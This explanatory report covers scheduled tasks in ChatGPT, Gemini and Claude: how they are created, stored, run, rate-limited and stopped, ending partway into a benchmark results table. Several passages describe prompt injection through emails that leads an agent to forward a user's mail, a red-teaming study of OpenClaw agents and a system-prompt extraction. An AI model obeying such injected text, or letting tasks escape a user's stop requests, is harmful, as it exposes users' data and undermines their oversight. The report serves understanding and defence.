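# Scheduled tasks in consumer AI assistants: how they run, who can see them and who can stop them

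## What scheduled tasks are and why stopping them is a separate problem

A scheduled task is a prompt that an AI assistant stores and carries out later, once or repeatedly, without a new request from the user. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer the feature, under names such as scheduled tasks, scheduled actions, schedules and automations. The task usually runs while the user is doing something else, often on the provider's computers. This is convenient, but it also means that closing the assistant, the usual way to stop software, may not stop a stored task.

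### A summary at seven in the morning

A user might ask an assistant to summarize the day's calendar and unread email at 7 a.m. every day. *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app* (Citron, 2025) uses nearly this example to announce Google's version of the feature. The scheduled task consists of a time and a piece of text. At seven, a language model reads that text, looks into the user's calendar and mailbox, and writes a new summary. An alarm set for the same time may look much like the task on the lock screen, but it plays the same sound every day and touches nothing else on the phone. With the task, the user cannot know beforehand which emails the model will pick out, or whether it will misread one of them.

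OpenAI's tutorial *Set up scheduled tasks* describes a similar job step by step. The user connects Gmail and Google Calendar to ChatGPT and asks for a short brief on each of today's meetings, with links to the relevant emails. Once the result looks right, the user adds a second prompt in the same chat, telling ChatGPT to do this every weekday at 9 a.m. "without sending messages or changing events". The task needs this instruction because Gmail is here a connected app, an outside service that the user has allowed the assistant to read or act in. The user's permissions determine what the assistant can do there. According to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, as it stood on 17 November 2026, an action that sends a message or changes outside data may also require the user's approval, and the task then pauses until the user has reviewed it.

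### How the feature developed

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date the first beta version of scheduled tasks to 14 January 2025, for subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Team plans. Fortune (2025) gave two examples of possible requests: a daily reminder to practise the guitar, which is barely more than an alarm, and an overview of the financial news when the market closed, which needs a model that can search and write. Google followed on 6 June 2025 with scheduled actions in the Gemini app, also for paying users.

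Later that year OpenAI tried something different with Pulse, a feature that did research overnight and delivered visual summaries in the morning. It drew its topics from the user's past chats and stored memories. Users could steer it, but they did not have to write a prompt or choose a time. Anthropic stayed closer to the original idea when it added scheduled tasks early in 2026 to Cowork, a desktop app in which Claude works with parts of the user's computer. The Decoder's *Claude's Cowork desktop app now runs scheduled tasks* lists a morning briefing and weekly spreadsheet updates among the uses.

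On 17 June 2026 OpenAI added a Scheduled page to ChatGPT's sidebar, where users can see their active tasks and pause, edit or delete them. Scheduled tasks were already seventeen months old, but in Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026), the writer admitted never having thought to use them. OpenAI retired Pulse at the same time, with fourteen days' grace for Pro users. In *ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI said proactive features had proved most useful when users could steer them, and it suggested a scheduled daily briefing as the replacement. This gave users modestly more control, because they can open and delete a scheduled briefing from their list of tasks.

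The next change instead expanded scheduling. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI opened it to free accounts. Engadget's *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* also reported that paying users could now have a prompt run when something happened in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, and that users could share tasks with one another. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents with their own cloud computers. A schedule is less central to a dot because the user gives it a goal and it keeps working towards that goal between conversations.

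Google has renamed its Gemini Spark agent Tasks. It launched Spark for subscribers in May 2026. The agent can run jobs, which Google called schedules, at a set time or in response to an event. In October the Spark name began to disappear. Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, described a new "Task" button on the mobile app's home screen and a "Scheduled" entry in the menu where Spark had been. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, also dates the name change to October. By 18 November the new name was official and the agent was free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India, according to Europa Press' *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026).

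On 24 October, Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* still used the old name throughout. It also stated twice that Spark's schedules are different from the scheduled actions in Gemini chats, which have their own instructions. Google Tasks, the company's to-do list, is a third feature, and Spark can edit it. OpenAI's products create similar but less confusion, because Codex, its coding tool, keeps automations that are separate from ChatGPT's scheduled tasks. Someone looking for a job they only partly remember must first know which of these features created it.

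### Triggers, runs and the machine that does the work

Each execution of a task is called a run, and whatever starts it is the trigger. The simplest trigger is a clock time. A trigger can also be an event in a connected app, such as a new email from a particular sender or a message in a Slack channel. Or the assistant can keep checking for a condition. In an example on OpenAI's help page, a user asks ChatGPT to say when a package has arrived. To deliver that one message, ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of the user's Gmail, titled "Package Delivery Watch". OpenAI calls this a monitoring task. It notifies the user only when it finds a relevant change, and it can end by itself once a defined end condition is met. Because it is otherwise silent, the user may not be able to tell whether it is still working or has stopped.

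How a user can stop a task depends partly on where it runs. ChatGPT can run a task in the cloud, on OpenAI's servers, if the task needs only connected apps. If it needs files on the user's own computer, OpenAI tells users to leave the computer on and the desktop app running. Switching off the computer therefore stops a local task but has no effect on one in the cloud.

Google's agent falls between the two. It can browse the web through Chrome on the user's own device or through a remote browser, and Google says that if the user shuts the laptop halfway through a job, Spark might continue in the remote browser. Europa Press reported in November that the renamed Tasks runs in Google's cloud on a virtual machine (a software-made computer that runs on a larger one) reserved for the user's account. Google's October help page seems to contradict itself on schedules. Google warns there that if a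 schedule runs while the user is offline, "you may not be able to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action", but its instructions for turning Spark off say that schedules will not run if the user's device is off. Perhaps the second statement covers only jobs that need the user's own machine, but Google does not say so, and a user who relied on it could be wrong.

### Agents, heartbeats and cron jobs

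Several of these products are agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system built on a language model that can plan and take actions towards a goal over many steps. A chatbot drafts an email, while an agent may also send it, read the reply and book the meeting. To do that over days, it needs something to start it running when nobody is typing.

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices or on a rented server, so anyone can see how it works. In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, gave them email accounts and access to a chat server, and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. OpenClaw has two mechanisms for acting without a message from a human.

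The heartbeat is a timer. Every 30 minutes by default, the gateway (the program that connects the model to its messaging channels and tools) prompts the agent to follow a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing on the list needs attention, the agent returns a fixed code word, which the gateway hides from the user. Otherwise the agent does what the list calls for, such as answering an email or running a script.

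A cron job is named after the program that has long run commands at set times on Unix computers. It runs at a particular time, and *Agents of Chaos* gives as one example a morning briefing at 7 a.m. every day. It can run in its own session, apart from the agent's main conversation, and deliver the result to a channel the user has chosen. So the same standing job could exist as a line in a text file or as an entry in a scheduler, and deleting one would leave the other in place.

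OpenClaw agents can edit their own instruction files. An agent with a long-term goal could therefore write a list of next steps in HEARTBEAT.md or a cron job and work through it unprompted. Shapira and colleagues were surprised to find that their agents hardly ever did this. Even an agent told to act autonomously tended to ask its owner for instructions. The result calls for some caution because both mechanisms were buggy during the study and scheduled jobs often failed to run, although the pattern did not change after the team upgraded the software. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since surpassed. An agent like OpenAI's dot, which the company built to keep going between conversations, may not behave the same way.

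Unattended runs also worsen a known weakness of language models called prompt injection, in which an assistant wrongly obeys text in an email, web page or file as an instruction. The model may be able to read this text even when the user can't see it. Google gives the example of hidden instructions that make an agent forward the user's emails to an outside service. To produce the 7 a.m. summary, the assistant reads whatever strangers have sent overnight, so anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model. Google has built in safeguards, such as asking for confirmation before the agent sends messages or makes purchases, but says that they offer no guarantee and that the user's active supervision is the most important protection. Scheduled runs lack that supervision, so Google advises users not to schedule tasks that involve sensitive information or actions.

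### Why stopping is a separate problem

Closing the ChatGPT app ends the app on that phone, and pressing stop during an answer ends that answer. A scheduled task is a separate record, usually stored on the provider's servers, and it remains there until somebody changes it or one of the provider's rules pauses or ends it. Other user actions affect the record only if the provider has linked them to it.

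Deleting the chat that belongs to a ChatGPT task pauses the task, and OpenAI may also pause inactive tasks. But users are unlikely to guess which actions affect a task. In the Chrome side panel, for instance, a Stop button ends the Google agent's web browsing, but the agent then looks for another way to continue, possibly in the remote browser. Google instructs users to cancel the whole task with a different Stop button, in the agent's text box.

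All of this concerns a single company's product, where one team could in principle connect every button to every record. Two companies' products may not be connected at all. For example, if an agent on someone's laptop has set up a daily task in that person's ChatGPT account, shutting down the agent does not by itself remove the task.

Being able to stop a scheduled task is part of a broader aim that AI safety researchers call corrigibility, which means that the people responsible for an AI system can correct it or shut it down, and the system does not resist or work around them. Much of the concern about corrigibility is about a future system that has some reason to avoid shutdown. Scheduled tasks raise the question in a more mundane form. The model that writes a 7 a.m. summary may comply with every request to stop that it receives, but the summary will still arrive the next day if the request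 was made in a chat window and the schedule is stored somewhere else.

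## How a task is created and what is stored

Most scheduled tasks start as an ordinary chat message, such as "every morning, tell me about delays on my train line". A language model turns the message into a text to run and a rule for when to run it. The model passes both to the provider's scheduling software through a tool, which is a function the model calls by writing out the values the function needs. The user sees little of this, and the stored task can differ from the request.

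### From a sentence to a stored record

ChatGPT's tool is called `automations`. *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks* (Willison, 2025), published the day after the feature launched, reproduces the instructions that the model received for using the tool. Willison, a programmer, obtained them by prompting ChatGPT to repeat the start of the conversation as raw text, so they come from the model's output and not from OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI may have changed them since.

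The model had to supply a title, a prompt and a schedule. The title was short and started with a verb, such as "Check train delays" for the train request. The prompt summarized the request as if the user were sending it to ChatGPT, for example "Search for delays on my train line and notify me if there are any". The timing went only in the schedule. If the user had not given a time, the model guessed one. If the request was to monitor something, the model also set how often to check, and the instructions suggested that once a week was usually enough.

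ChatGPT stores a paraphrase of the user's request. If the request ends by asking ChatGPT not to email anyone, the user depends on the model to include that instruction in the summary. It probably does so most of the time, but later runs follow the stored prompt, so users have good reason to open the task and read it. OpenAI's *Automations*, a guide for Codex users, recommends a "durable" prompt for jobs that keep returning to the same conversation. Such a prompt covers what to do each time, how to decide whether anything is important enough to report, and when to stop or ask the user, which few people spell out in a casual request.

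The scheduling software then saves the task or returns an error, for instance because the user already has too many active tasks. As of late November 2026, OpenAI allows three active tasks on Free and Go accounts, five on Plus, ten on Business and Edu, and fifteen on Pro and Enterprise. Google allows 50 active schedules for its Gemini agent, according to its *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*. With either product, a user at the limit can pause a task to make room for another.

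If the save succeeds, the model confirms it in a few words. Willison's text gives "Got it! I'll remind you in an hour" as an example and includes an instruction to ChatGPT not to refer to tasks as a feature separate from itself. Such a reply sounds natural in conversation, but a user who reads only that will not learn that the task is now in a list, where they can open and delete it.

### One rule, worked through to dates

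The model writes the schedule in iCalendar, the format that calendar programs use to exchange events. Willison thought this a sensible choice because the model already knew the format. For "every morning", the instructions gave this rule:

`RRULE:FREQ=DAILY;BYHOUR=9;BYMINUTE=0;BYSECOND=0`

RRULE stands for recurrence rule, and the rest means once a day at 09:00:00. If a user in New York makes the request on the afternoon of Thursday 29 October 2026, 9 a.m. has already passed, so the first run is due at 9 a.m. on Friday and the second at the same time on Saturday. New York is four hours behind UTC, the reference time that servers commonly use, on those days, so both runs are at 13:00 UTC.

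Early on Sunday 1 November, New York's clocks went back an hour. 9 a.m. was now 14:00 UTC, so the third run should have come 25 hours after the second. The scheduler can only get this right if it has New York recorded as the task's time zone. With a fixed offset of four hours behind UTC, it would have delivered Sunday's summary at 8 a.m.

The rule itself contains no time zone, but ChatGPT evidently stores one elsewhere, because OpenAI lists the original time zone among the contents of a shared task link. OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT handles clock changes. Google says that a time-based schedule stays locked to the time zone where the user created it. If the New Yorker flies to Los Angeles, a 7 a.m. Gemini briefing will arrive at 4 a.m. local time until the user asks Gemini to change it. The older scheduled actions in Gemini chats also fix the location. According to *Schedule actions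 in Gemini Apps*, a Google help page, a daily weather report keeps using the location where the user set it up, unless the user edits the action to name another.

A monthly task can skip months that don't include its scheduled date. In Google's workplace product, a job set for the 30th does not run in February, according to Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions*. A report requested for "the end of the month" could be missed in the same way if the model turns that phrase into a fixed date.

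One-off requests need no recurrence rule. For a task due "in 15 minutes", ChatGPT's model left the schedule empty and supplied a fifteen-minute offset, from which the software could calculate the start time.

The daily rule also has no end. An iCalendar rule repeats indefinitely unless it includes a last date or a number of repetitions. The user who wanted train news during a month of engineering works will still be getting it next year, unless somebody changes the task or OpenAI pauses it for inactivity. ChatGPT lets users set an end date, but they have to think of it themselves. Android Authority's *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks* describes opening a task in June 2026 and finding a side pane with the repeat interval, the time and an optional end date.

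### Which assistants ask first

According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, the user starts by describing the job and answering any questions Claude has. Claude then proposes a name, a schedule and instructions, and creates the task only after the user approves it by clicking "Schedule".

ChatGPT generally informs the user after a task is created. OpenAI says the confirmation appears in the conversation. The Android Authority reviewer asked in one sentence for a stock price every afternoon at four, and a tile immediately appeared with the task's name, its frequency and a switch to pause it. The reviewer then moved the check to five o'clock by replying in the same thread. For tasks that respond to events in other apps, OpenAI's instructions include a review of the trigger, the condition and the prompt, along with any authorization the app needs. This is closer to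 Claude's procedure, though OpenAI does not mention a final button.

Accounts conflict on whether users must confirm Gemini's scheduled actions. In June 2025, Li reported in *Gemini Scheduled Actions now available on Android, iOS, and web* that Gemini confirms an action and enables it automatically. An earlier 9to5Google report on the Android version described the same behaviour and a card with a Pause button. Google's help page, however, tells users to click Edit "before you schedule the action", which implies a step between the request and scheduling, and Digital Citizen's *Gemini Scheduled Actions* instructs readers to confirm the action to save it. Google may have added the step after launch. For the newer Gemini agent, Google's instructions for creating a schedule by chat end when the user submits the request and don't mention confirmation.

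For a reminder to water the plants, an extra click to approve the task is a nuisance, and the pause switch is good enough. Approval matters more when the model has misunderstood the request or is acting on text that did not come from the user, as with the planted tasks covered in a later section. A person who has to approve the task has a chance to spot the problem. If the assistant only sends a notice afterward, the task is already active, and a user who has left the conversation may miss the notice.

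Users can write a task's instructions themselves in a form instead of having the model summarize a chat request. ChatGPT has a "New task" button on its Scheduled page, and Claude offers "Set up manually". Gemini's form works only for time-based schedules, and the user must enter a name, a time and instructions before pressing "Create".

### What the record holds

The forms and help pages show much of what each company stores. A dash in this table means the company's help pages do not describe that field.

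| Field | ChatGPT | Gemini agent | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title or name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timing or event | Yes | Yes | Timing only |
| Time zone | Yes | Yes, fixed at creation | — |
| End date | Optional | — | — |
| Model | For some tasks | — | Optional |
| Approval mode | — | — | Yes |
| Folder on the computer | — | — | Optional |
| Who or what created it | — | — | — |

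The approval mode controls how much Claude can do without asking when the task runs. If the user picks a folder, Anthropic switches on a setting called "Require this computer", and the task runs only while the computer is awake and Claude's desktop app is open. Other tasks run remotely. Anthropic also says that on its individual paid plans, tasks that users created on their own computers move to the cloud automatically. After the move, a task can run with the laptop closed, even if the user never edited it.

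A record can also lack things the user expects it to include. For example, OpenAI says that a ChatGPT task created inside a project cannot read the files uploaded to that project when it runs.

The last row of the table is empty because none of the companies documents a field where the user could look up a task's origin, though they may well log it internally. A ChatGPT task made in a conversation keeps a link to that conversation, and the Gemini agent lists a task's schedules beside the thread they belong to, so the user can often go back and read the original request. But Google anticipates that users will sometimes be unable to find the thread. The stored prompt is poor evidence of a task's origin. ChatGPT's model was told to write it in the user's voice, so a task the user dictated could look the same as one that another program requested through the user's account.

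OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Shapira and colleagues studied, stores the authority given to an automation's connected tools. According to OpenClaw's documentation, these tools keep only the authority captured when the user created or reauthorized the automation, and OpenClaw checks that authority against current policy at each run. This limits what an old task can do but does not identify who asked for it.

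### Clock times, checks and events

Claude's form offers hourly, daily, weekly and weekday schedules, plus a "manual" setting for tasks that run only on demand. ChatGPT and Gemini can also start a task when something happens elsewhere.

IT Brief New Zealand noted in June 2026 that ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can check at most once an hour. The event-triggered tasks that OpenAI added in August instead use webhooks, messages that one online service sends to another when something changes. If a delivery email arrives at 10:05, an hourly check might not find it until 11:00, while a webhook can start the task soon after it arrives.

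To create an event-triggered task, the user connects the app and describes the event in Work, ChatGPT's mode for longer jobs. The supported events are narrow:

- In Gmail, a task can respond to any new message or only to messages from a certain sender or with a certain subject.
- In Slack, it can respond to new messages in a channel, but only after someone has added @ChatGPT to that channel.
- In GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, it can respond to activity on pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in a repository the user has authorized.

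Free and Go users cannot create event-triggered tasks. OpenAI limits every other user to 30 runs an hour and 720 a day across all their event-triggered tasks. The daily limit allows 30 runs every hour, so a busy Slack channel could in principle keep ChatGPT running around the clock. OpenAI may group several events into one run.

At the end of September, OpenAI announced that supported plugins could also start automations through events in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. The user still has to ask for a task, because installing a plugin does not create one.

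Google divides the Gemini agent's schedules into three types. A time-based schedule runs once or at intervals from hourly to yearly. A Gmail monitor starts the task when an email matches a Gmail filter. In Google's example, Gemini drafts a reply when the user's manager sends a message that contains something to do. A topic monitor follows news, finance, sports or local events. For example, a user can ask to hear about every new food pop-up in the city. ChatGPT's app events include no close equivalent to topic monitors. Google advises against using monitors for anything urgent, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale.

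ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can do a similar job to Gemini's topic monitors, since they search the web and compare the results with earlier runs. The products differ more in how users can adjust the trigger. In ChatGPT, the user reviews the trigger and the condition as separate items. Gemini's form cannot create a Gmail or topic monitor. To change what sets one off, the user must choose "Edit with Gemini" and describe the change in words, which the model interprets as it did the original request.

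Other people can also influence when an event-triggered task runs, which they can't do with a task set for a fixed time. Anyone whose email matches the filter can start a Gmail task, at any hour and as often as the cap allows.

### Copies made from a shared link

A ChatGPT user can also get a task from someone else. The owner opens the task's menu on the Scheduled page, selects "Share" and copies a link. The link contains a snapshot of the task's title, instructions, schedule and original time zone, and for some tasks the choice of model or mode. OpenAI leaves out the owner's name, chat history, earlier results, memories, custom instructions, files and app credentials. Anyone with a link from a personal account can read the full instructions, and the title may appear in a messaging app's preview, so OpenAI warns against putting passwords or health details in either. Only members of the same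 workspace can open a link made in a company or university account.

The recipient reviews the task, adjusts the time if necessary and selects "Schedule task". ChatGPT then starts a new conversation and creates a separate task in the recipient's account. The new task uses the recipient's own apps and permissions and counts as one of their tasks.

Suppose Maria shares a link to her weekly summary of local planning applications with two neighbours, and each schedules a copy. Later she notices that the instructions name the wrong district. If she corrects her own task, the link still holds the old version until she opens the sharing dialog and copies the link again, and the neighbours' tasks don't change even then. If she deletes the link, nobody else can open it, but her task and the two copies continue. If she deletes her chat, her task pauses but the link still works.

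This independence protects the neighbours, because Maria cannot rewrite a task that has access to their email. It also means that a faulty or unwanted task can spread in copies its owner can't control. OpenAI describes no way for the owner to recall them. The link also omits the owner's name, so a recipient who finds the task months later may not remember where it came from.

### Tasks the user did not ask for

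Sometimes a schedule is a by-product of another request. Codex users can install skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, and OpenAI says a skill can create or update automations. In its example, a skill for looking after a pull request sets up a recurring job that checks the pull request's status and fixes problems reviewers raise. A user who wanted help with the pull request may not have thought about a schedule.

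The provider can also add a task that the user did not create. OpenAI says that connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create one called "Weekly finances update". People who already used Finances, the feature that analyses spending and investments, may get a single notification when the task appears. They can pause or delete it from the Scheduled page like any other task.

OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* explains how to connect a bank account and what happens next: ChatGPT syncs the data, sorts the transactions and may show suggested prompts and a summary. It does not mention the weekly task, so a user could read the instructions carefully, connect an account and still be surprised by it.

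The weekly update itself seems fairly harmless, since it uses data that the user chose to connect and ChatGPT cannot move money or pay bills. But it goes further than suggesting a task, and in January 2025 the instructions that Willison published told the model to lean towards not suggesting tasks at all. OpenAI began extending Finances to Free and Go accounts in the United States in October, so the update may now reach users who are limited to three active tasks. OpenAI does not say whether the update counts towards that limit.

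## What happens when a task runs

When a trigger fires, the provider's software opens a session, gives the model the stored prompt and lets it work until it finishes, fails or needs input from the user. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, published on 7 July 2026, gives the example of a briefing scheduled for 6 a.m. on Monday. Claude works through email threads, call transcripts and recent news, writes a document for a client meeting, and drafts a follow-up email without sending it. The user reads the results after the run ends.

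### From the trigger to the result

Anthropic describes a run most fully for Claude Code, its tool for programmers, which has its own cloud scheduled tasks. Anthropic used to call these routines, and parts of the app still do. As of 12 November 2026, a run normally starts a new session on Anthropic's servers. The session copies the user's code from GitHub and receives the saved prompt as its assignment. According to *Claude Code Routines*, an online guide to the feature, the prompt used to arrive labelled as an untrusted background notification, and Claude could refuse to act on it.

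The saved prompt has limited authority. The trigger shows only that an authorized session on the user's account stored the prompt earlier, so Anthropic does not count the prompt as approval for anything Claude does during the run. If a user writes "you have my permission to close old tickets" into a task in March, Claude treats that sentence as an instruction when the task runs in November, but not as the user's consent. Text that another program sends with the trigger has even less authority. Claude receives it marked as untrusted data and follows instructions in it only if the saved prompt says to.

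Claude then reads what the task needs from the connected apps. A new Claude Code task includes every connector on the user's account unless the user removes some, and Claude can use them to write as well as read, under the user's identity. A Slack message from a 6 a.m. run carries the user's name, so a colleague who replies right away may not realize that the user is still asleep.

The last step is to deliver the result. ChatGPT sends it as a push notification or an email, according to OpenAI Academy's *Tasks* (2025). Claude keeps each run as a session that the user can open from the task's history. Claude Code labels a failed run "Error" and leaves a successful one unlabelled, but it counts a run as successful if the session ended without a reported fault. The user has to read the transcript to find out whether a website blocked Claude, a tool was missing, or Claude could not do the work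 at all. If the user archives the session of a successful run, its status changes to "Cancelled".

### What one run leaves for the next

Each scheduled run in Claude Cowork is its own session, but some things carry over. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, Claude saves the files it delivers and discards its working files. Cloud runs can also use what Claude remembers from the user's chats and add to that memory, but sessions on the user's own computer don't use memory. A user who corrects a mistake in Monday's briefing therefore can't be sure that next Monday's run will use the correction, and would do better to edit the stored instructions.

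ChatGPT's monitoring tasks also draw on earlier runs, since a task that reports a change in a price has to know the old price.

When the Gemini agent uses a remote browser, Google saves the cookies for future sessions, including those that keep the user signed in to websites. It also keeps the files from any code the agent ran on its remote computer. A scheduled run could therefore begin with access to a site where the user last signed in weeks earlier. Users can delete this data in the agent's settings. Google may also delete browser data on its own, and the user then has to sign in again.

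### Where the run happens

When Anthropic first added scheduled tasks to Cowork, they ran on the user's computer. TechRadar's *Good new for forgetful workers* reported that the computer had to be awake with the Claude app open. Otherwise, Claude skipped the task and ran it once both conditions were met. If the laptop was closed at 6 a.m., the 6 a.m. briefing would have run only after its owner opened the laptop and the app.

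Since July, Cowork's scheduled tasks have been able to run with no device online. The automatic move to the cloud also covers Team and Enterprise accounts with Cowork's cloud mode turned on. Tasks with the "Require this computer" setting still can't run while the laptop is closed.

When the desktop app is closed, a cloud run can't reach local files, control the user's browser or operate other programs on the computer. The run continues with what it can still reach, so it may start on time but return less than the user expected.

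It is unclear whether the Gemini agent's schedules run when the user's device is off. Google says they will not on its contradictory help page of 24 October, but on its separate page about schedules, as it stood on 29 July 2026, it said that Spark runs in the cloud and keeps working with the device off.

The July statement is more credible because it directly answers a question about how schedules work and fits Europa Press' November report of a virtual machine in Google's cloud. The October line may be a drafting error. Even a job that begins in Chrome on the user's device might continue in the remote browser, although it would stop there at any page that asks the user to sign in. So a switched-off device probably limits what a Gemini run can do without preventing it from starting.

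### When a run needs permission

The companies handle approvals differently when the user is away. If an action needs approval, ChatGPT pauses the task until the user reviews it. OpenAI advises users to check for a pending approval if an event-triggered task stops responding. ChatGPT appears to pause the whole task, not just the one run, so a daily task that needs approval on Tuesday could also miss Wednesday's run if the user doesn't notice.

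If the user has set a connector's tool to "Always ask", Anthropic says a scheduled Claude task may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. It doesn't say what decides between the two. For example, if a weekly summary of Slack and email needs permission to use the Slack tool, it could arrive late with both sources or on time with only the email. In the second case, a reader might assume Slack was quiet that week.

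Anthropic promised in its July announcement that Cowork would send questions to the user's phone and that nothing would go out without the user's approval. Claude Code's cloud tasks run with less supervision. They normally use what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. A single block doesn't end the run, but after repeated blocks a permission prompt appears in the session and stays there until somebody answers it. Some actions prompt the user even in auto mode, such as those that match a rule requiring Claude to ask.

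The Gemini agent should ask for confirmation before it sends messages, buys things, changes the user's data or submits a web form. Google says the agent also asks before every task that involves browsing the web. A task scheduled to check a shop's website at 3 a.m. would then presumably wait until morning, although Google does not explain what happens to the run if nobody answers. Google advises users to check their tasks regularly for requests.

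### How many runs the limits allow

All three companies limit how often a task can repeat, and OpenAI and Google also limit how many tasks can be active. The table gives the published limits and the most runs a day they would allow. A dash means the company's help pages give no figure.

| Product and plan | Active tasks | Highest frequency | Most runs a day | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | 3 | Daily | 3 | Nov 2026 |
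| ChatGPT Go | 3 | Hourly, if eligible | 72 | Nov 2026 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 5 | Hourly | 120 | Nov 2026 |
| ChatGPT Business, Edu | 10 | Hourly | 240 | Nov 2026 |
| ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise | 15 | Hourly | 360 | Nov 2026 |
| ChatGPT event-triggered tasks (not Free or Go) | — | 30 runs an hour in total | 720 | Nov 2026 |
| Gemini agent, timed schedules | 50 | Hourly | 1,200 | July 2026 |
| Gemini scheduled actions | 10 | — | — | July 2025 |
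| Claude Cowork | — | Hourly | — | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Code cloud tasks | — | Hourly per task, 100 runs an hour in total | 2,400 | Dec 2026 |

Most of these ceilings are the number of active tasks multiplied by 24. A ChatGPT Pro user with fifteen hourly tasks would get 360 runs a day. Replacing one of those tasks with an event-triggered task that watches a very busy Slack channel could raise the total to 1,056 (336 hourly runs plus 720 event-triggered ones). OpenAI says hourly schedules need an "eligible paid plan" but doesn't say whether Go qualifies, so the figure of 72 for Go is tentative.

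The Gemini agent's limits date from before Google made it free in several countries, and free users may have lower limits. Android Authority's *Gemini now lets you schedule tasks ahead of time* (2025) and 9to5Google both gave a limit of ten scheduled actions in Gemini chats, but that figure is even older.

Claude Code's limits have changed the most. When Anthropic launched routines in April 2026, a Pro user could run five a day, a Max user fifteen, and Team and Enterprise users twenty-five, according to *Introducing routines in Claude Code*. By December, *Claude Code Routines* listed only hourly caps, including 100 scheduled runs for each account. Scheduled runs above that cap wait. Calls from other programs have a separate cap, and calls above it fail with an error. Claude Code discards GitHub events above their own cap, so a proposed code change might never get its review.

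Few users could come near these ceilings, because every run also uses part of a general allowance. Once a Gemini user reaches the usage limit, schedules don't run and other Gemini features may be unavailable. A long afternoon of chatting could therefore prevent that evening's scheduled report from running, and a schedule that uses too much of the allowance could leave its owner unable to chat.

The Gemini agent can also work on only fifteen tasks at once. Google says a schedule will not run if fifteen tasks are already in progress, and does not mention a queue. If a user set all fifty schedules for 7 a.m., thirty-five of them might not run. To reach 1,200 runs a day, the user would have to spread the schedules across each hour.

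OpenAI says that a completed task in an ordinary ChatGPT chat can use the plan's allowance even when it doesn't post an update, because the model still does its work in the background. For example, if the package takes five days to arrive, the hourly check for it may run 120 times to send one notification. A forgotten monitoring task can keep using the allowance with no message to remind the user that it exists.

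When a Claude Code task reaches the subscription's usage limit, Anthropic rejects further runs until the limit resets. If the account has usage credits turned on, the runs continue instead, and Anthropic charges for them.

### Late and missed runs

Scheduled tasks do not always start at the exact time chosen. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code run set exactly on the hour can start several minutes late, and suggests choosing a time such as 9:07. It gives no reason, but presumably many people schedule tasks on the hour. 9to5Google reported in 2025 that Gemini's scheduled actions run within an hour of the selected time. Google says the newer agent's run times are approximate and that heavy traffic can delay them. Users on ChatGPT's free plan can choose only a broad period, such as the morning.

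None of this matters much for a news summary, but an ordinary alarm is better for a reminder to join a call or take something out of the oven.

Sometimes the model gets the time wrong when it creates the task. *I let ChatGPT Tasks schedule my day*, published by Tom's Guide, describes a reminder to take a break during work that arrived by email at 3 a.m., twelve hours off, and suggested a cup of coffee and a stretch. In that case the scheduler may well have worked perfectly, and the user could have found the error by reading the stored time. Engadget quoted OpenAI in June 2026 as saying that all tasks had become "faster and more reliable", but OpenAI's help page gives no rate of late or missed runs, so the claim is hard to judge.

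Broken connections can also stop a task from running. If Claude Code loses its access to GitHub, it skips the task's runs for up to 72 hours. The runs resume automatically if the user reconnects within that time; otherwise, the task turns off. OpenAI tells users whose event-triggered task isn't responding to check that the connected app is still authorized.

### How well agents remember a job for later

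In ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, scheduling software keeps track of the time and starts the model when a task is due. An agent that works through its own list of jobs has to do more of this itself. It must remember what it agreed to do, recognize when to do it, and drop jobs the user has cancelled. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether an agent picks the right actions when they are due. It uses a simulated week of 80 steps, adapted from a board game that psychologists use to study forgetting in people. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses how to continue the day. It must also pick the actions that are due from a menu that mixes real jobs with decoys.

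The agent has 81 jobs to carry out. Some are due at a certain time and others after an event, such as a slot opening at a clinic. The agent can't see the clock, its email or nine other sources of information unless it asks for them. During the week, the user also makes eleven changes: two cancel a job, six reschedule one and three revise one in some other way.

The score, called Set-F1, penalizes both forgetting and acting too freely:

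Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due actions the agent chose, FP is the number it chose that were not due, and FN is the number of due actions it missed. Suppose three actions are due and the agent chooses one of them, plus one that is not due. Then TP is 1, FP is 1 and FN is 2, which gives a score of 2/5, or 40%. An agent that chose every available action would miss none of the due ones, but its false positives would lower its score.

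Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight setups. The simplest was a single agent with no help. In the second, the agent kept a to-do list. The next three used a heartbeat, a periodic nudge to check the hidden sources. In one of these, the agent could choose to turn it on; in the other two, the software imposed it every 60 or every 30 simulated minutes. In the sixth, three specialist agents advised a coordinator. The last two reused the specialists' evidence but replaced the coordinator's judgment with a vote, which had to be unanimous in one setup and needed only a majority in the other.

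| Setup | Average Set-F1 | False actions per simulated week | Changed jobs done on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 25 | 37.5% |
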